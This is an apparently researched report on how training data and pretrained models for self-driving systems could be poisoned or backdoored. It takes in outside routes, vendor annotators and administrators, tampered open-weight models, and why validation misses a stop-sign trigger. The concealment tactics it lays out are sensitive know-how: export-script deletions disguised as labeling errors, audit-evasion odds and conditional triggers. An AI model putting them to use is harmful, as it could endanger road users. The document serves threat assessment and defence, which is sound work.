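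An outsider may be able to influence the data that Gemini and Genie 3 learn from, though he cannot edit the models themselves. General-purpose models typically train on large amounts of material from the public web, and Waymo describes Genie 3's training set as an extremely large and diverse set of videos. Someone could upload thousands of pictures or videos in the hope that Google would collect them. His material would then have to pass Google's filtering and affect the model despite all the other data in the training set. That effect would also have to survive Waymo's own training on driving data and the distillation into smaller models. He would have almost no control over the result and no way to check at each stage whether the attack was working.

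Anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) of NVIDIA's models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model built on NVIDIA's own vision-language model (VLM), Cosmos-Reason, and reports tests on real roads. NVIDIA designed the system so that a developer could replace Cosmos-Reason with "any off-the-shelf VLM backbone". A developer who did so would also have to trust whoever trained the replacement.

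Even NVIDIA's own models incorporate other companies' work. Some of the driving data used to train Cosmos-Reason was reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The smaller model in *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Alpamayo may not contain Alibaba's weights, however, because its Cosmos backbone is a different size and may have another origin. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reuses a video encoder from Alibaba's Wan2.2 without retraining it, but that encoder is used for video generation, and Alpamayo 2 uses the reasoning part of Cosmos 3.

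There is no sign that anyone tampered with any of these components, but a carmaker that adopts one model may depend on several organisations it has never dealt with and may be unable to inspect what they did. KE:SAI points out that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 but neither the 80,000 hours of data nor the full training recipe, so a developer cannot search the original data for stop signs with missing boxes.

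### Are open models already in production cars?

NVIDIA intended the early Alpamayo releases for research and development. It now distributes the whole family under a licence that permits commercial use, modification and resale. NVIDIA counts more than 500,000 downloads, but a download could come from a student, a carmaker or an automated test, so the figure is little evidence that production vehicles use the models.

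The largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA expects developers to run it in data centres. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a version with 2 billion parameters for use in the vehicle. On NVIDIA's in-car computer, this smaller model takes 160–190 milliseconds to go from camera image to planned path. It is designed for production cars, but that does not mean a carmaker has put it in one.

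The best candidate is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a consumer car with driver assistance. Electrek reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed it would be the first production vehicle to ship with NVIDIA's full driving software, including Alpamayo's reasoning. NVIDIA's announcement of the car describes an AI system that does the core driving alongside a conventional safety system, but it does not name Alpamayo, so it is reasonable to treat the model's presence in the CLA as reported but unconfirmed. Even if Alpamayo is there, NVIDIA developed both the model and the driving software, so the car would not show a manufacturer adopting a model from a developer it does not work with.

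Other carmakers are moving in the same direction. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) cites ORION, a vision-language-action driving framework that Xiaomi's car division has introduced, as an example of industry interest. But that description does not establish that Xiaomi's cars on the road use ORION.

### How a shared model widens access

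An open model can affect a production car without running in it. NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo 2 Super for teaching smaller models, evaluating their driving and labelling recordings. Developers can use it to add explanations of driving decisions to their private fleet data, and NVIDIA says this can cut labelling from months to days. In NVIDIA's own evaluation on 8,000 clips, the automatic explanations scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' explanations, so a few planted errors could be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

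Using one model for several jobs could also give an outsider the wrong labels he can't create himself. Suppose the shared model has a backdoor that makes it ignore stop signs with yellow squares on them, and an attacker stages a scene with such a sign on the street. As a labeller, the model would label the scene as if there were no sign. As a teacher, it would train a smaller model to drive through the junction without stopping, and as a critic it might rate that driving as acceptable. A developer could reduce this risk by using an unrelated model for at least one of these jobs.

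An open licence lets the attacker alter his own copy of Alpamayo, but not the copy on NVIDIA's page. To spread a backdoor, he could publish his version as an improved one on Hugging Face, where developers share models, and wait for someone to use it. He would then have complete control over the weights, which he could not get through a staged scene or a web page. A major developer would probably take the original from NVIDIA and check that the file had not changed. A small company in a hurry might be less careful, especially if the altered version scored well on a public test.

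An outsider might also locate where a developer keeps its copy. Trend Micro found exposed software repositories, some holding AI models that outsiders could overwrite. The finding did not involve vehicles, but it suggests that developers sometimes leave such storage open to tampering.

The survey suggests that many companies would at least be exposed to this route. Grosse and colleagues found that 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, while 24.3% used no third-party models. But that was in 2023, before NVIDIA offered Alpamayo to carmakers, and most respondents worked in other industries, so the survey doesn't show how many vehicle developers fine-tune third-party models now.

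### Which route is most plausible

| Route | Control over what the model learns | Reach | Evidence of use in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | Complete if the attacker can alter the weights; very little through web data | Potentially several developers, and several stages of training at each | Strong for Waymo's in-house models; unconfirmed for open models adopted from outside |
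| Fleet recordings | Low, because the developer selects and labels the clips | Usually one developer | Strong |
| Public driving datasets | High over any clip the attacker can alter, but he can seldom alter one | Every developer that trains on the dataset | Weak |

Pretrained models rank first, mainly because one altered model could affect so much of the training process. This ranking depends on developers adopting outside models. If they all built on a parent company's models, as Waymo does, an outsider could influence those models only through web data, and this route would rank second or lower.

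Fleet recordings come second. They are certainly used to train production systems, and almost anyone can get a scene into them, but an outsider has little influence over what the model learns from that scene. Public driving datasets come last because an attacker would need both a way to change the data and a production developer that trains on it, and neither is well documented.

All three routes look difficult for an outsider acting alone. For the yellow-square attack, the probability of write access, P(W), is close to zero if the attacker must remove the box from a developer's private clips, and somewhat higher if the developer downloads its labeller from a source the attacker can tamper with.

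## What insiders and suppliers could do

The yellow-square attack depends on deleting boxes that an outsider cannot reach, but people inside the supply chain add, move and delete boxes as part of their jobs.

Insiders and suppliers differ greatly in how much they can change. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 people at a carmaker, five suppliers and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. It describes a supply chain in which one company may label the recordings, another may train the perception software, and the carmaker builds the result into a car. Waymo does more of this work in-house and labels automatically, so the engineers who maintain its labelling system probably have much of the influence that an annotation vendor has elsewhere.

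The table compares the people along this chain. Permissions vary between companies, and the entries are inferences from the work each person does.

| Who | What they can change | How much of the data | Who checks | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator at a vendor | Labels on assigned clips | A tiny share | A second annotator or an auditor, for some clips | The annotator's account name on each label, if the software logs it |
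| Vendor manager | Instructions, assignments, audit settings | Everything the vendor labels | The customer, on delivery | Written instructions and messages |
| Administrator of the labelling software | Suggested labels, categories, exported files | Everything the vendor labels | Possibly nobody, if the change comes after the audit | System logs, which the administrator may control |
| Data engineer at the developer | Selection, labels, deletions | Potentially the whole dataset | Colleagues and automatic checks | Earlier versions of the dataset, if the company keeps them |
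| Model engineer | Training code, the mix of data, the weights | The whole model | Code reviewers and validation tests | Code history and training records |
| Supplier of a finished component | Everything inside the component | Every car that uses it | The carmaker, mostly by testing how it behaves | The supplier's own records |

### How vendors divide and check the work

A vendor splits the recordings into small tasks and spreads them over many annotators. If 1,000 annotators share the work equally and each clip goes to one person, each annotator labels 0.1% of the data.

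One way to check the work is repeat labelling, in which several annotators label the same clip separately and the vendor keeps the majority answer. If three randomly chosen annotators label each clip, a lone saboteur always loses the vote. If 20 of the 1,000 conspire, the chance that at least two of them get the same clip is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012.

Out of 500 clips with a yellow square, the conspirators would expect to win the vote on fewer than one and lose it on about 29. Each loss would leave a record that someone had failed to mark an obvious stop sign. But labelling everything three times costs roughly three times as much, so a vendor may do it for only part of the data.

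Auditing is cheaper, because a reviewer checks only a sample of the labels. A vendor can also use known-answer tasks, which are clips it has already labelled correctly and mixes in with ordinary work to score its annotators. These tasks are good at exposing careless annotators, but they would probably miss a saboteur who mislabels only signs with a yellow square, since the known clips are unlikely to include one.

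It is unsafe to assume that every annotation vendor uses all the methods above. A university researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that there was too much data for manual review to be economically viable, and a research engineer at a supplier recalled annotation companies that wanted 95% accuracy but relied on manual review. Neither of them worked for an annotation company. A quality expert who did complained that the process had no feedback loop, so annotators kept repeating the same mistakes. The study's nineteen interviews cannot establish how common weak checking is.

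### What one annotator could get past an audit

In a dataset of 10 million frames, an annotator who labels 0.1% handles 10,000. If the annotator alters n frames and auditors check a random 5% of the dataset, the chance that they check none of the altered frames is 0.95^n. The annotator's chance of escaping the audit is higher than this if auditors can fail to recognise an alteration in a frame they check.

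That assumption is generous to the auditors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a person inspecting mislabelled examples is likely to detect them, which is reasonable for a truck labelled as a deer. A missing box may be easier to overlook, because a reviewer who checks the existing boxes one by one has nothing to click on where a box is missing. If an auditor recognises an altered frame with probability r, the chance of escaping detection becomes (1 − 0.05r)^n.

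| Altered frames | Share of the dataset | Escape if auditors recognise all | Escape if they recognise half | Escape if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001% | 60% | 78% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.0005% | 8% | 28% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.005% | Practically zero | 0.0003% | 8% |

With perfect auditors, the annotator's chance of escaping detection falls below one half at 14 alterations. A good auditor would almost certainly notice at least one of 500 alterations, even though they would make up only 0.005% of the dataset.

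But an auditor who recognises a wrong label may not suspect sabotage. If an annotator accidentally mislabels 2% of 10,000 frames, auditors who check 500 of them would find about 10 errors. If the annotator also sabotages 100 frames, they would find about 15, and a vendor that tolerates 5% errors would accept up to 25. The auditors would correct the roughly five sabotaged frames in the sample, and the other 95 or so would go to the customer.

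So the audit may protect the dataset less than 0.95^n implies. The annotator's small share of the work limits the attack more reliably, especially if the attack needs a particular trigger. If an accomplice stages 500 clips with yellow squares and all 500 reach the vendor, the annotator would receive half a clip on average. To get more, the annotator would need control over who labels what.

### Backdoors made with labels alone

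An annotator might not need staged clips if they use a trigger that is absent from the training pictures. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) shows that this is possible for small image classifiers and names colluding annotators as a threat.

The researchers first trained a model on conventionally poisoned pictures, which had both the trigger and a wrong label, and recorded how its parameters changed. They then searched for labels that would change a model's parameters in nearly the same way when it trained on clean pictures. They needed to change only the 1,000 labels that the search scored as most useful, or 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The resulting model put 99.4% of pictures with the trigger into the attacker's chosen category, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 1.8%. The researchers tested the model alone,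 without a vehicle.

An annotator would struggle to repeat this attack. If each annotator labels 0.1% of the data, 20 of them would have to follow the attacker's list for every label, and they would fail their first task with a known answer. The search that produces the list also uses the training images, and each annotator sees very few of them, though Jha and colleagues report that the attack still works with incomplete knowledge of the data and the model. The 99.4% result used a wave pattern added to the whole image, which a sticker on a stop sign could not reproduce.

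A cruder label-only attack suits driving better. Jha and colleagues describe an earlier method for models that recognise several things in one picture. The trigger is a particular combination of objects, which for a car might be a stop sign, a bus and a bicycle in the same frame. The attacker deletes the sign's box from such frames, and the model may learn to miss the sign whenever all three appear. This requires no optimisation or stickers. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also allows for backdoors that ordinary, unaltered pictures activate. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the combination can also occur by chance, possibly in the developer's own tests.

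The lone annotator still has too few frames. If stop signs appear in 1% of frames, this annotator sees about 100 such frames, and perhaps two or three of those also contain a bus and a bicycle.

### The people who set the rules

A vendor manager could poison the labels without editing any, by changing the annotators' instructions. For example, the manager could add the line "Do not mark signs that carry stickers or graffiti." The annotators would comply in good faith, and the auditors would pass the work because they check it against the same instructions.

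Annotators might not object to a bad instruction. Several of the people Saeeda and colleagues interviewed said annotators often do not know what the labels are for. Instructions can also change as they pass from the carmaker through its suppliers to the person drawing the boxes. A perception expert at an annotation company argued against making annotators read 140 pages of guidelines. The same expert said annotators might systematically mislabel a group such as red cars, perhaps because supervisors had interpreted the rules differently. A saboteur could pass off a bad instruction as the same kind of misunderstanding.

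The instruction is too broad, though. Plenty of real signs have stickers on them, so the finished model would miss many of those too, and a developer with ordinary test data would probably notice. The manager could narrow the rule to small yellow squares, but then every annotator would have a strangely specific instruction in writing.

The administrator of the labelling software can be more precise than an annotator and needs no cooperation from annotators. After they finish, the software usually converts their labels into the customer's format. A short addition to the conversion code could find stop signs with a yellow patch and leave out their boxes. Reviewers working inside the software would not see the omissions, because the labels there would still be correct. The administrator could alter all 500 staged clips, compared with an expected half a clip for the annotator.

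The administrator could also interfere at the start, when software suggests labels for annotators to correct. One interviewed researcher said that annotators trusted these suggestions too much. If the software failed to suggest a box for the marked sign, some annotators would not add one, and the logs would attribute the omission to them.

A vendor can prevent much of this by not letting anyone change the export step alone. The customer can also compare a sample of the delivered labels with the images. If the customer finds missing boxes, however, the vendor could plausibly blame a software fault, since Saeeda and colleagues heard that unstable labelling tools sometimes corrupt box coordinates.

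*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes an even more selective approach for segmentation, in which the model assigns a category to every pixel. Attackers relabelled only the pixels of the object they cared about, so a reviewer who glanced at the frame would find the road, sky and buildings correctly labelled. According to the survey, wrongly labelled examples can evade manual inspection when data comes from many sources at large scale. This is broadly consistent with the earlier view that inspectors would spot them, because at that scale people inspect only a small part of the data.

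### Data engineers and suppliers of finished components

After the vendor delivers its labels, data engineers match them to recordings, remove duplicates and decide which clips the model will learn from. One of them could delete the 500 boxes directly, or keep the altered clips and discard correctly labelled clips of the same junction. Some data engineers also write the automatic checks, so they already come close to meeting the first two conditions, write access and getting past the data checks.

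Still, the deletions could leave a clear record. If the company keeps every version of its dataset, comparing Monday's version with Tuesday's would show all 500 deletions and the account that made them. But someone would have to make that comparison, and routine corrections may have changed a million other labels the same day. The record also depends on the quality of the logging, which Saeeda and colleagues found to be a recurrent weakness in annotation work.

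A supplier that sells a finished perception component controls everything that went into it. The carmaker might receive a camera with trained software inside and never see the training images or labels. It can test whether the camera detects stop signs, but ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor. The interview study *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) found that carmakers and their partners had no settled way to define and agree on metrics for data and annotation quality. Without such metrics in its contract, a carmaker will find it hard to show that a supplier's labels are bad.

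A supplier's employee is a greater concern than the supplier itself, which has an obvious reason not to sabotage its own product. An employee's backdoor could reach every carmaker that buys the component. Consumer cars built from purchased systems are more exposed to this risk. A robotaxi company that trains its own models has more insiders who could plant a backdoor and fewer outsiders, and it can at least inspect its insiders' work.

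### What known insiders have done

The survey reply about labellers who feared automation gave no details of what the labellers changed. The better-documented cases come from AI companies outside the vehicle industry.

The closest thing to poisoning is an allegation by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which dismissed an intern in August 2024 for having "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had injected code and altered parameters, causing up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called the reported losses seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*).

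The company then sued the former intern, whom Insurance Journal (2024) names as Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that Tian, dissatisfied with how it allocated resources, tampered with code during June and July 2024. Tian has repeatedly denied involvement. If the allegation is true, an insider with a grievance sabotaged a training project for weeks by tampering with its code rather than its data.

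Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded the pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he was founding an AI company in China and telling potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

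A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found no indication that Ding had intended to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

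The third case is unproven. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with illegally intercepting oral communications. Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that a camera installed afterwards showed him checking behind the television. The device model sells for $24, according to Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*, and investigators recovered no files from its memory card.

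Prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on Alfozan's computer and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. The published accusations concern eavesdropping, and none involves tampering with a model.

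### What the cases suggest about insiders' aims

Two of these three cases involve taking information, and the third involves alleged damage. Theft obviously appeals to an insider with plans elsewhere. Ding hoped to build a business with what he copied, and he would have gained nothing if Google's systems had stopped working. He also only needed to read files, whereas a saboteur has to change them.

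An insider with a grudge wants to cause damage, probably soon and in a way that hurts the employer. Interfering with a training project wastes computing power within days. Few disgruntled employees are likely to want a backdoor, which may do nothing for a year and then make a vehicle fail at a junction, endangering someone who had no part in the dispute.

Three cases are far too few to estimate the ratio of thieves to saboteurs, and they are skewed toward acts that leave evidence. Ding's uploads left records, and whoever hid the recorder left it in the room. A deleted bounding box looks like a labeling mistake, so data sabotage could be more common than the public cases suggest.

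The insider may also be acting for someone else. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, reports that criminal groups offer money to disgruntled or recently dismissed workers and sometimes supply the malware. Some groups place their own people inside companies under false identities. McConnell, a lawyer, is writing about ransomware and stolen data, but the same approach could work on the administrator of a vendor's labelling software. That person controls far more labels than an annotator does and may attract less scrutiny than an engineer at the developer.

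### Why tamper with the data at all?

An insider who can poison the data can often do something simpler. A model engineer who wants a car to ignore marked stop signs could train the backdoor into the weights directly and test it within hours. An engineer who works on the vehicle's software could write a rule that discards the sign after the model has detected it, or try to slip a bad update into a release. None of these attacks depends on 500 clips surviving selection or on the model learning the intended behavior from them. The ByteDance allegation is consistent with this, since the intern is said to have targeted the code.

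An insider might tamper with training data instead of code because companies may review data less closely. In a well-run software team, a second engineer reads each code change before it goes in, and the version history records who wrote it. Nobody can check 10 million frames this way. Code that ignores stop signs with yellow squares also has no innocent explanation, whereas missing bounding boxes are a common labeling error. An insider who removes some can blame fatigue, a bad instruction or the software.

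This reply is plausible, but Saeeda and colleagues, who documented thin review and poor logging of labels, did not measure how carefully the same companies review code. Code review can fail too. By ByteDance's account, the alleged tampering continued into a second month, and Tian could still deny it.

A larger attack is also harder to deny. One missing box on a sign with a yellow square could pass for an accident. But if 500 such boxes are missing while the boxes on 50,000 ordinary signs are intact, an investigator who compares the two groups will not believe that fatigue was the cause. The attacker needs enough altered examples to teach the model the pattern, and anyone who searches for the pattern can find it in those examples.

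An engineer who can replace the model's weights has less reason to poison its training data. A model file is a long list of numbers, and a reviewer cannot read a backdoor in it any more easily than in a dataset. Replacing the file therefore offers much of the concealment of poisoning with far more control. The main advantage of poisoning is that the altered data may remain in use after the engineer has left, because the developer replaces the weights with each new version but may train several versions on the same clips.

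Poisoning is usually a worse choice for a model engineer, who can change the code or weights directly. An annotator can't, so poisoning is the only option, but one annotator controls too few labels to do much. Poisoning is most plausible for the people in between, such as the administrator of a vendor's labelling software or a data engineer who cannot touch the vehicle's code. They can change thousands of labels and have no easier way into the car. An assessment of insider poisoning should start with these people and how many of them could make such a change without a second person seeing it.

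## Whether a backdoor would last from the training set to the vehicle

Suppose the administrator of a vendor's labelling software has deleted the bounding boxes from 500 clips of marked stop signs, and nobody has noticed. Published experiments give good reason to think that a detector trained on those clips could learn to ignore the marked signs. There is much less evidence that a released version would still ignore them, or that this would change what the whole vehicle does.

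### What driving models have learned in the laboratory

Many of the published attacks assume access like the administrator's, because they change labels as well as sensor data. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) poisoned four models that find lane markings in camera images. They altered 10% of the images in two public datasets, adding a patch of mud or a traffic cone to the road. The new labels moved every lane line 60 pixels to one side in some attacks, and bent the lines away or removed them in others.

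On TuSimple, a dataset of highway scenes, average success ranged from 81% to 95% depending on the model. On CULane, which has crowded city streets, it ranged from 67% to 76%. Liao and colleagues then photographed real cones on closed roads, and one of the models gave a success rate of 57% over 100 pictures. (For shifted lines, the rate counts lane points that end up where the attacker wants them, so it does not mean that 57 pictures worked and 43 failed.)

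Making the lane lines disappear was usually the easiest attack, but it is probably the least dangerous. A lane-keeping system that detects no lines would normally stop steering and alert the driver, whereas one that detects them in the wrong place may steer towards them.

In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked models that estimate distance from a single camera image, again with 10% of the data altered. The car in front disappeared from the poisoned models' distance estimates whenever it carried a printed patch. Untampered models put more than 95% of all pixels within roughly 25% of their true distance, but the poisoned models did so for only 17–33% of the pixels on a patched car. When Guo and colleagues put the patch on a real car, the estimated distance changed a good deal, but they had no true distances to compare it with and so give no success rate.

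In the oldest and most realistic physical test, *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues poisoned a LiDAR detector so that it missed cars with a certain kind of object on the roof. Altered scans made up 14% of the training data. The researchers then fitted a LiDAR to a car and drove it towards a Honda with a cargo bag or an exercise ball on its roof, from 30 metres away to 5. The detector missed the Honda in 89–97% of the scans. The test measured only what a research model detected, not how a vehicle reacted.

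Outsiders can seldom change labels, so more people could carry out attacks that leave them unchanged. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) kept the labels and altered only 16 of 3,260 LiDAR training scans (0.5%), adding a dense ball of laser points to a car in each. When they later added the same ball to pedestrians and cyclists, the detector reported 73% of them as cars. With a ball of randomly placed points, the figure was 42%.

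But both of those detectors were trained on poisoned data. The comparison did not test the trigger on a detector trained on clean data, and a ball of points two metres across might well confuse one. Parsons and Li had also shaped the ball so that a different detector would mistake it for a car. Some of the 73% may therefore be due to a runtime attack rather than a backdoor.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) tested an attack further along the chain from camera to steering. It targeted a video world model, which predicts the next few frames from the last few, and a second model that uses the prediction to plan a path. In 5% of the training sequences, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the first four frames but not the next four. The world model learned to predict that such riders vanish. In 86.2% of the test scenes, it erased the rider and the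 second model planned to drive on. The same happened in 12.5% of scenes with an untampered world model, so the poisoning accounts for most of the failures.

In the last experiment, reported in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues removed half the points from some of the three-dimensional shapes in a training set to make a classifier worse in general. They used no trigger, so this was not a backdoor test. They also tested whether adding computer-generated shapes would reduce the damage, and found that adding them increased it.

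| Experiment | Task and data | Share altered | Main result | Access assumed | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Finding cars in LiDAR scans (KITTI) | 14% | Up to 92% of marked cars missed | Supplies labelled scans; knows the model's design | Model alone, on scans of a physical scene: 89–97% |
| Liao and colleagues | Finding lanes (CULane, TuSimple) | 10% | 67–95% average success | Training set and labels; knows the model | Model alone, on photographs of a physical scene: 57% |
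| Guo and colleagues | Estimating distance (modified KITTI) | 10% | 17–33% of a marked car's pixels roughly right | Training set and labels | Model alone, on a physical scene; no success rate |
| Parsons and Li | Finding road users in LiDAR scans (KITTI) | 0.5% | 73% reported as cars; 42% for the control | Adds scans but cannot change labels | Model alone, on digitally altered scans |
| Shuai and colleagues | Predicting video and planning a path (nuScenes) | 5% | 86.2% unsafe; 12.5% when untampered | Adds altered video during fine-tuning | Two linked models, on digitally altered video |
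| Lazrag and colleagues | Classifying computer-drawn shapes (ModelNet) | 40% | 17.6% with generated shapes; 5.8% without | Adds shapes but cannot change labels | Model alone; effect on a vehicle calculated |

None of these researchers ran a poisoned model in a driving simulator or put one in a commercial vehicle. Each experiment also began with the altered examples already in the training set.

### A much larger dataset

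A developer would first select which recordings to use. Selection could remove most of the clips that an outsider had staged, but it would not remove clips that an administrator edited afterward. The experiments have no selection step, so they don't show how many staged clips would remain.

In two experiments, attacks succeeded less often when a smaller share of the data was altered. In the 2022 LiDAR experiment, the basic attack succeeded 92% of the time when altered scans made up 14% of the data, above 70% at 6%, and above 50% at 2%. In Shuai and colleagues' experiment, halving the share from 5% to 2.5% cut success from 86% to 70%. None of the routes into a large private dataset gives an attacker anything close to a 10% share, so if success depends on the share, 500 clips probably achieve nothing.

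But a backdoor's success may depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset. The laboratory datasets are tiny, so 14% was only about 520 scans and 2% about 65. An attacker with 500 clips, each showing the sign in 50 frames, would supply 25,000 altered frames, more than any of these experiments used. But frames from one clip are nearly identical, so a model would learn much less from them than from 25,000 separate pictures.

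The most useful single test for a production system would keep the number of altered examples fixed while making the clean dataset 10 or 100 times larger, but none of the six experiments did this. The argument that the number of altered clips matters, rather than their share of the data, is that a model trains on each one once per pass, however large the dataset, and that few ordinary clips show a yellow square on a stop sign to counteract what it learns from them. The argument that their share matters is that laboratory models train for many passes. Guo and colleagues used 20, and the detector that Parsons and Li poisoned had the equivalent of about 40. A company with exabytes of recordings may use far fewer, so its model would train on each altered clip only a few times.

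Oprea's remark that a few dozen samples could be enough would hold for a large fleet only if number counts for more than share.

### New labels for old recordings

Relabelling probably threatens the yellow-square attack more than any other stage. A developer that improves its automatic labeller has good reason to run it again over old recordings. If the new labeller draws the missing boxes, the 500 clips would train the model to detect the objects despite the yellow square. Relabelling could just as easily restore the lane lines that Liao and colleagues moved and the boxes that Zhang and colleagues removed. A developer with its own LiDAR could also remeasure distances instead of accepting the ones in the dataset. None of the three groups describes testing its attack against relabelling.

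New labels would not remove the backdoor if the administrator's export script deleted the same boxes from every delivery. They also would not stop the attack in Parsons and Li, which used correct labels.

The world model has no labels in the usual sense. It learns to predict the next frames of a video, so the frames without the rider are its training target, and a labeller has nothing to correct. The altered video would still conflict with other recordings of the same moment, since the camera would show a rider where the LiDAR had measured empty road. Shuai and colleagues used only the front camera, so they did not test their attack against that comparison.

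People and software that look only at the sensor data do poorly at spotting poisoned samples. Zhang and colleagues made a stealthier version of their attack, with fake vehicles that blended into the surrounding points, and asked 50 online participants to mark all the vehicles in a set of scans. Participants picked out the fakes in only 13.5% of the observations. Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned pictures, and it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. The low rate for cones is unsurprising, since cones are normal on roads. The sign of a label attack is a wrong label on an ordinary picture, and neither test involved comparing pictures or scans with their labels.

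### Retraining, smaller models and generated data

Developers retrain often, but in the two direct tests, further training weakened the backdoor only slightly or not at all. Liao and colleagues trained a poisoned lane model on clean data for another 50 passes, and the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. Guo and colleagues gave their distance models five rounds of extra training and saw no drop.

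The backdoor would be more likely to last at a developer that had not discovered the tampering. Both groups retrained on clean data, but the developer would still have the 500 clips in its dataset, and each new version of the model would learn from them again, even if training started from scratch. The backdoor is more likely to fade if the developer drops old recordings as newer ones arrive, or happens to add a few marked signs with correct labels.

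The model also has to be made small enough to run in a car. One way to do this is distillation, which trains a smaller student model on the outputs of the original, or teacher, model. Neither group tried it. Whether the backdoor survives would presumably depend on the images used to train the student. If they include marked signs, the student would learn the teacher's error, but otherwise its training may contain no examples of that error.

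Both groups tried pruning, which removes parts of a network that seem to contribute little. Removing 10% of each distance model made no difference to the attack. When Liao and colleagues removed 400 of the 512 units in one layer of their lane model, the attack's success rate fell to 16%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 74% to 21%, which is too low for a model to be released.

In the experiment most relevant to pretrained models, Shuai and colleagues poisoned the world model, froze it so that later training could not change it, and then trained the path-planning model on clean data alone. The resulting planner still drove on in 90% of the scenes with the rider. A developer that freezes an outside model and builds on it may therefore keep any backdoor it contains, even if the developer's own recordings are clean. Continuing to train the whole system might weaken the backdoor, but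 Shuai and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence on augmentation, which enlarges a dataset with altered or generated copies, is mixed. The 2022 LiDAR attack made one detector, PointPillars, miss 83% of marked cars and another, VoxelNet, miss 63%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that VoxelNet's augmentation may explain its lower rate.

Lazrag and colleagues found the reverse. With 40% of the training shapes damaged, the additional objects the classifier missed amounted to 5.8% of the test set when no generated shapes were added to the training data, and 17.6% when they were. Only half the test set belonged to the class under attack, so 17.6% of the test set is about 35% of that class. The model that generated the extra shapes had learned from the damaged ones and produced more like them. A generator trained on data that was only 0.05% poisoned would have much less to copy, so this result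 is a weak guide to the effect of 500 poisoned clips.

### Why validation can miss it

Before a release, a developer tests the new version on recordings it kept out of training, but backdoored models can do well on these tests. One of the poisoned lane models scored 74.2% on clean city pictures, compared with 75.0% for the unpoisoned one. The world model that Shuai and colleagues poisoned scored slightly better than the clean version on both the realism of its predicted video and the accuracy of the planned path.

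A longer test would not necessarily change this. Let t be the share of test scenes that contain the trigger, a the error rate on scenes without it, and b the error rate on scenes with it. The developer measures

error rate = (1 − t) × a + t × b.

If t is zero, b has no effect on the score. The model gets the same score whether it fails on 1% of triggered scenes or on all of them, however many miles it drives.

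If a vehicle passes a million stop signs and misses none, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its miss rate for similar signs is below three in a million. That estimate doesn't apply to a sign on which an attacker has stuck a yellow square, because the test included no signs like it.

Engineers might discover the backdoor by chance. If one real sign in 100,000 happened to carry a yellow square, a million signs would include about ten, and the poisoned detector would miss them all. Those ten misses would hardly change the overall error rate, but an engineer who compared them could notice that every sign had a yellow square.

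An attacker can make such accidents rarer by making the backdoor depend on a second condition. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes conditional backdoors in models that assign a category to every pixel. In its example, the model mistakes a car for road only if the car is red and carries the trigger. If the yellow square worked only with a red car beside the sign, and one sign in 50 had a red car beside it, the expected number of accidental failures would fall from ten to 0.2.

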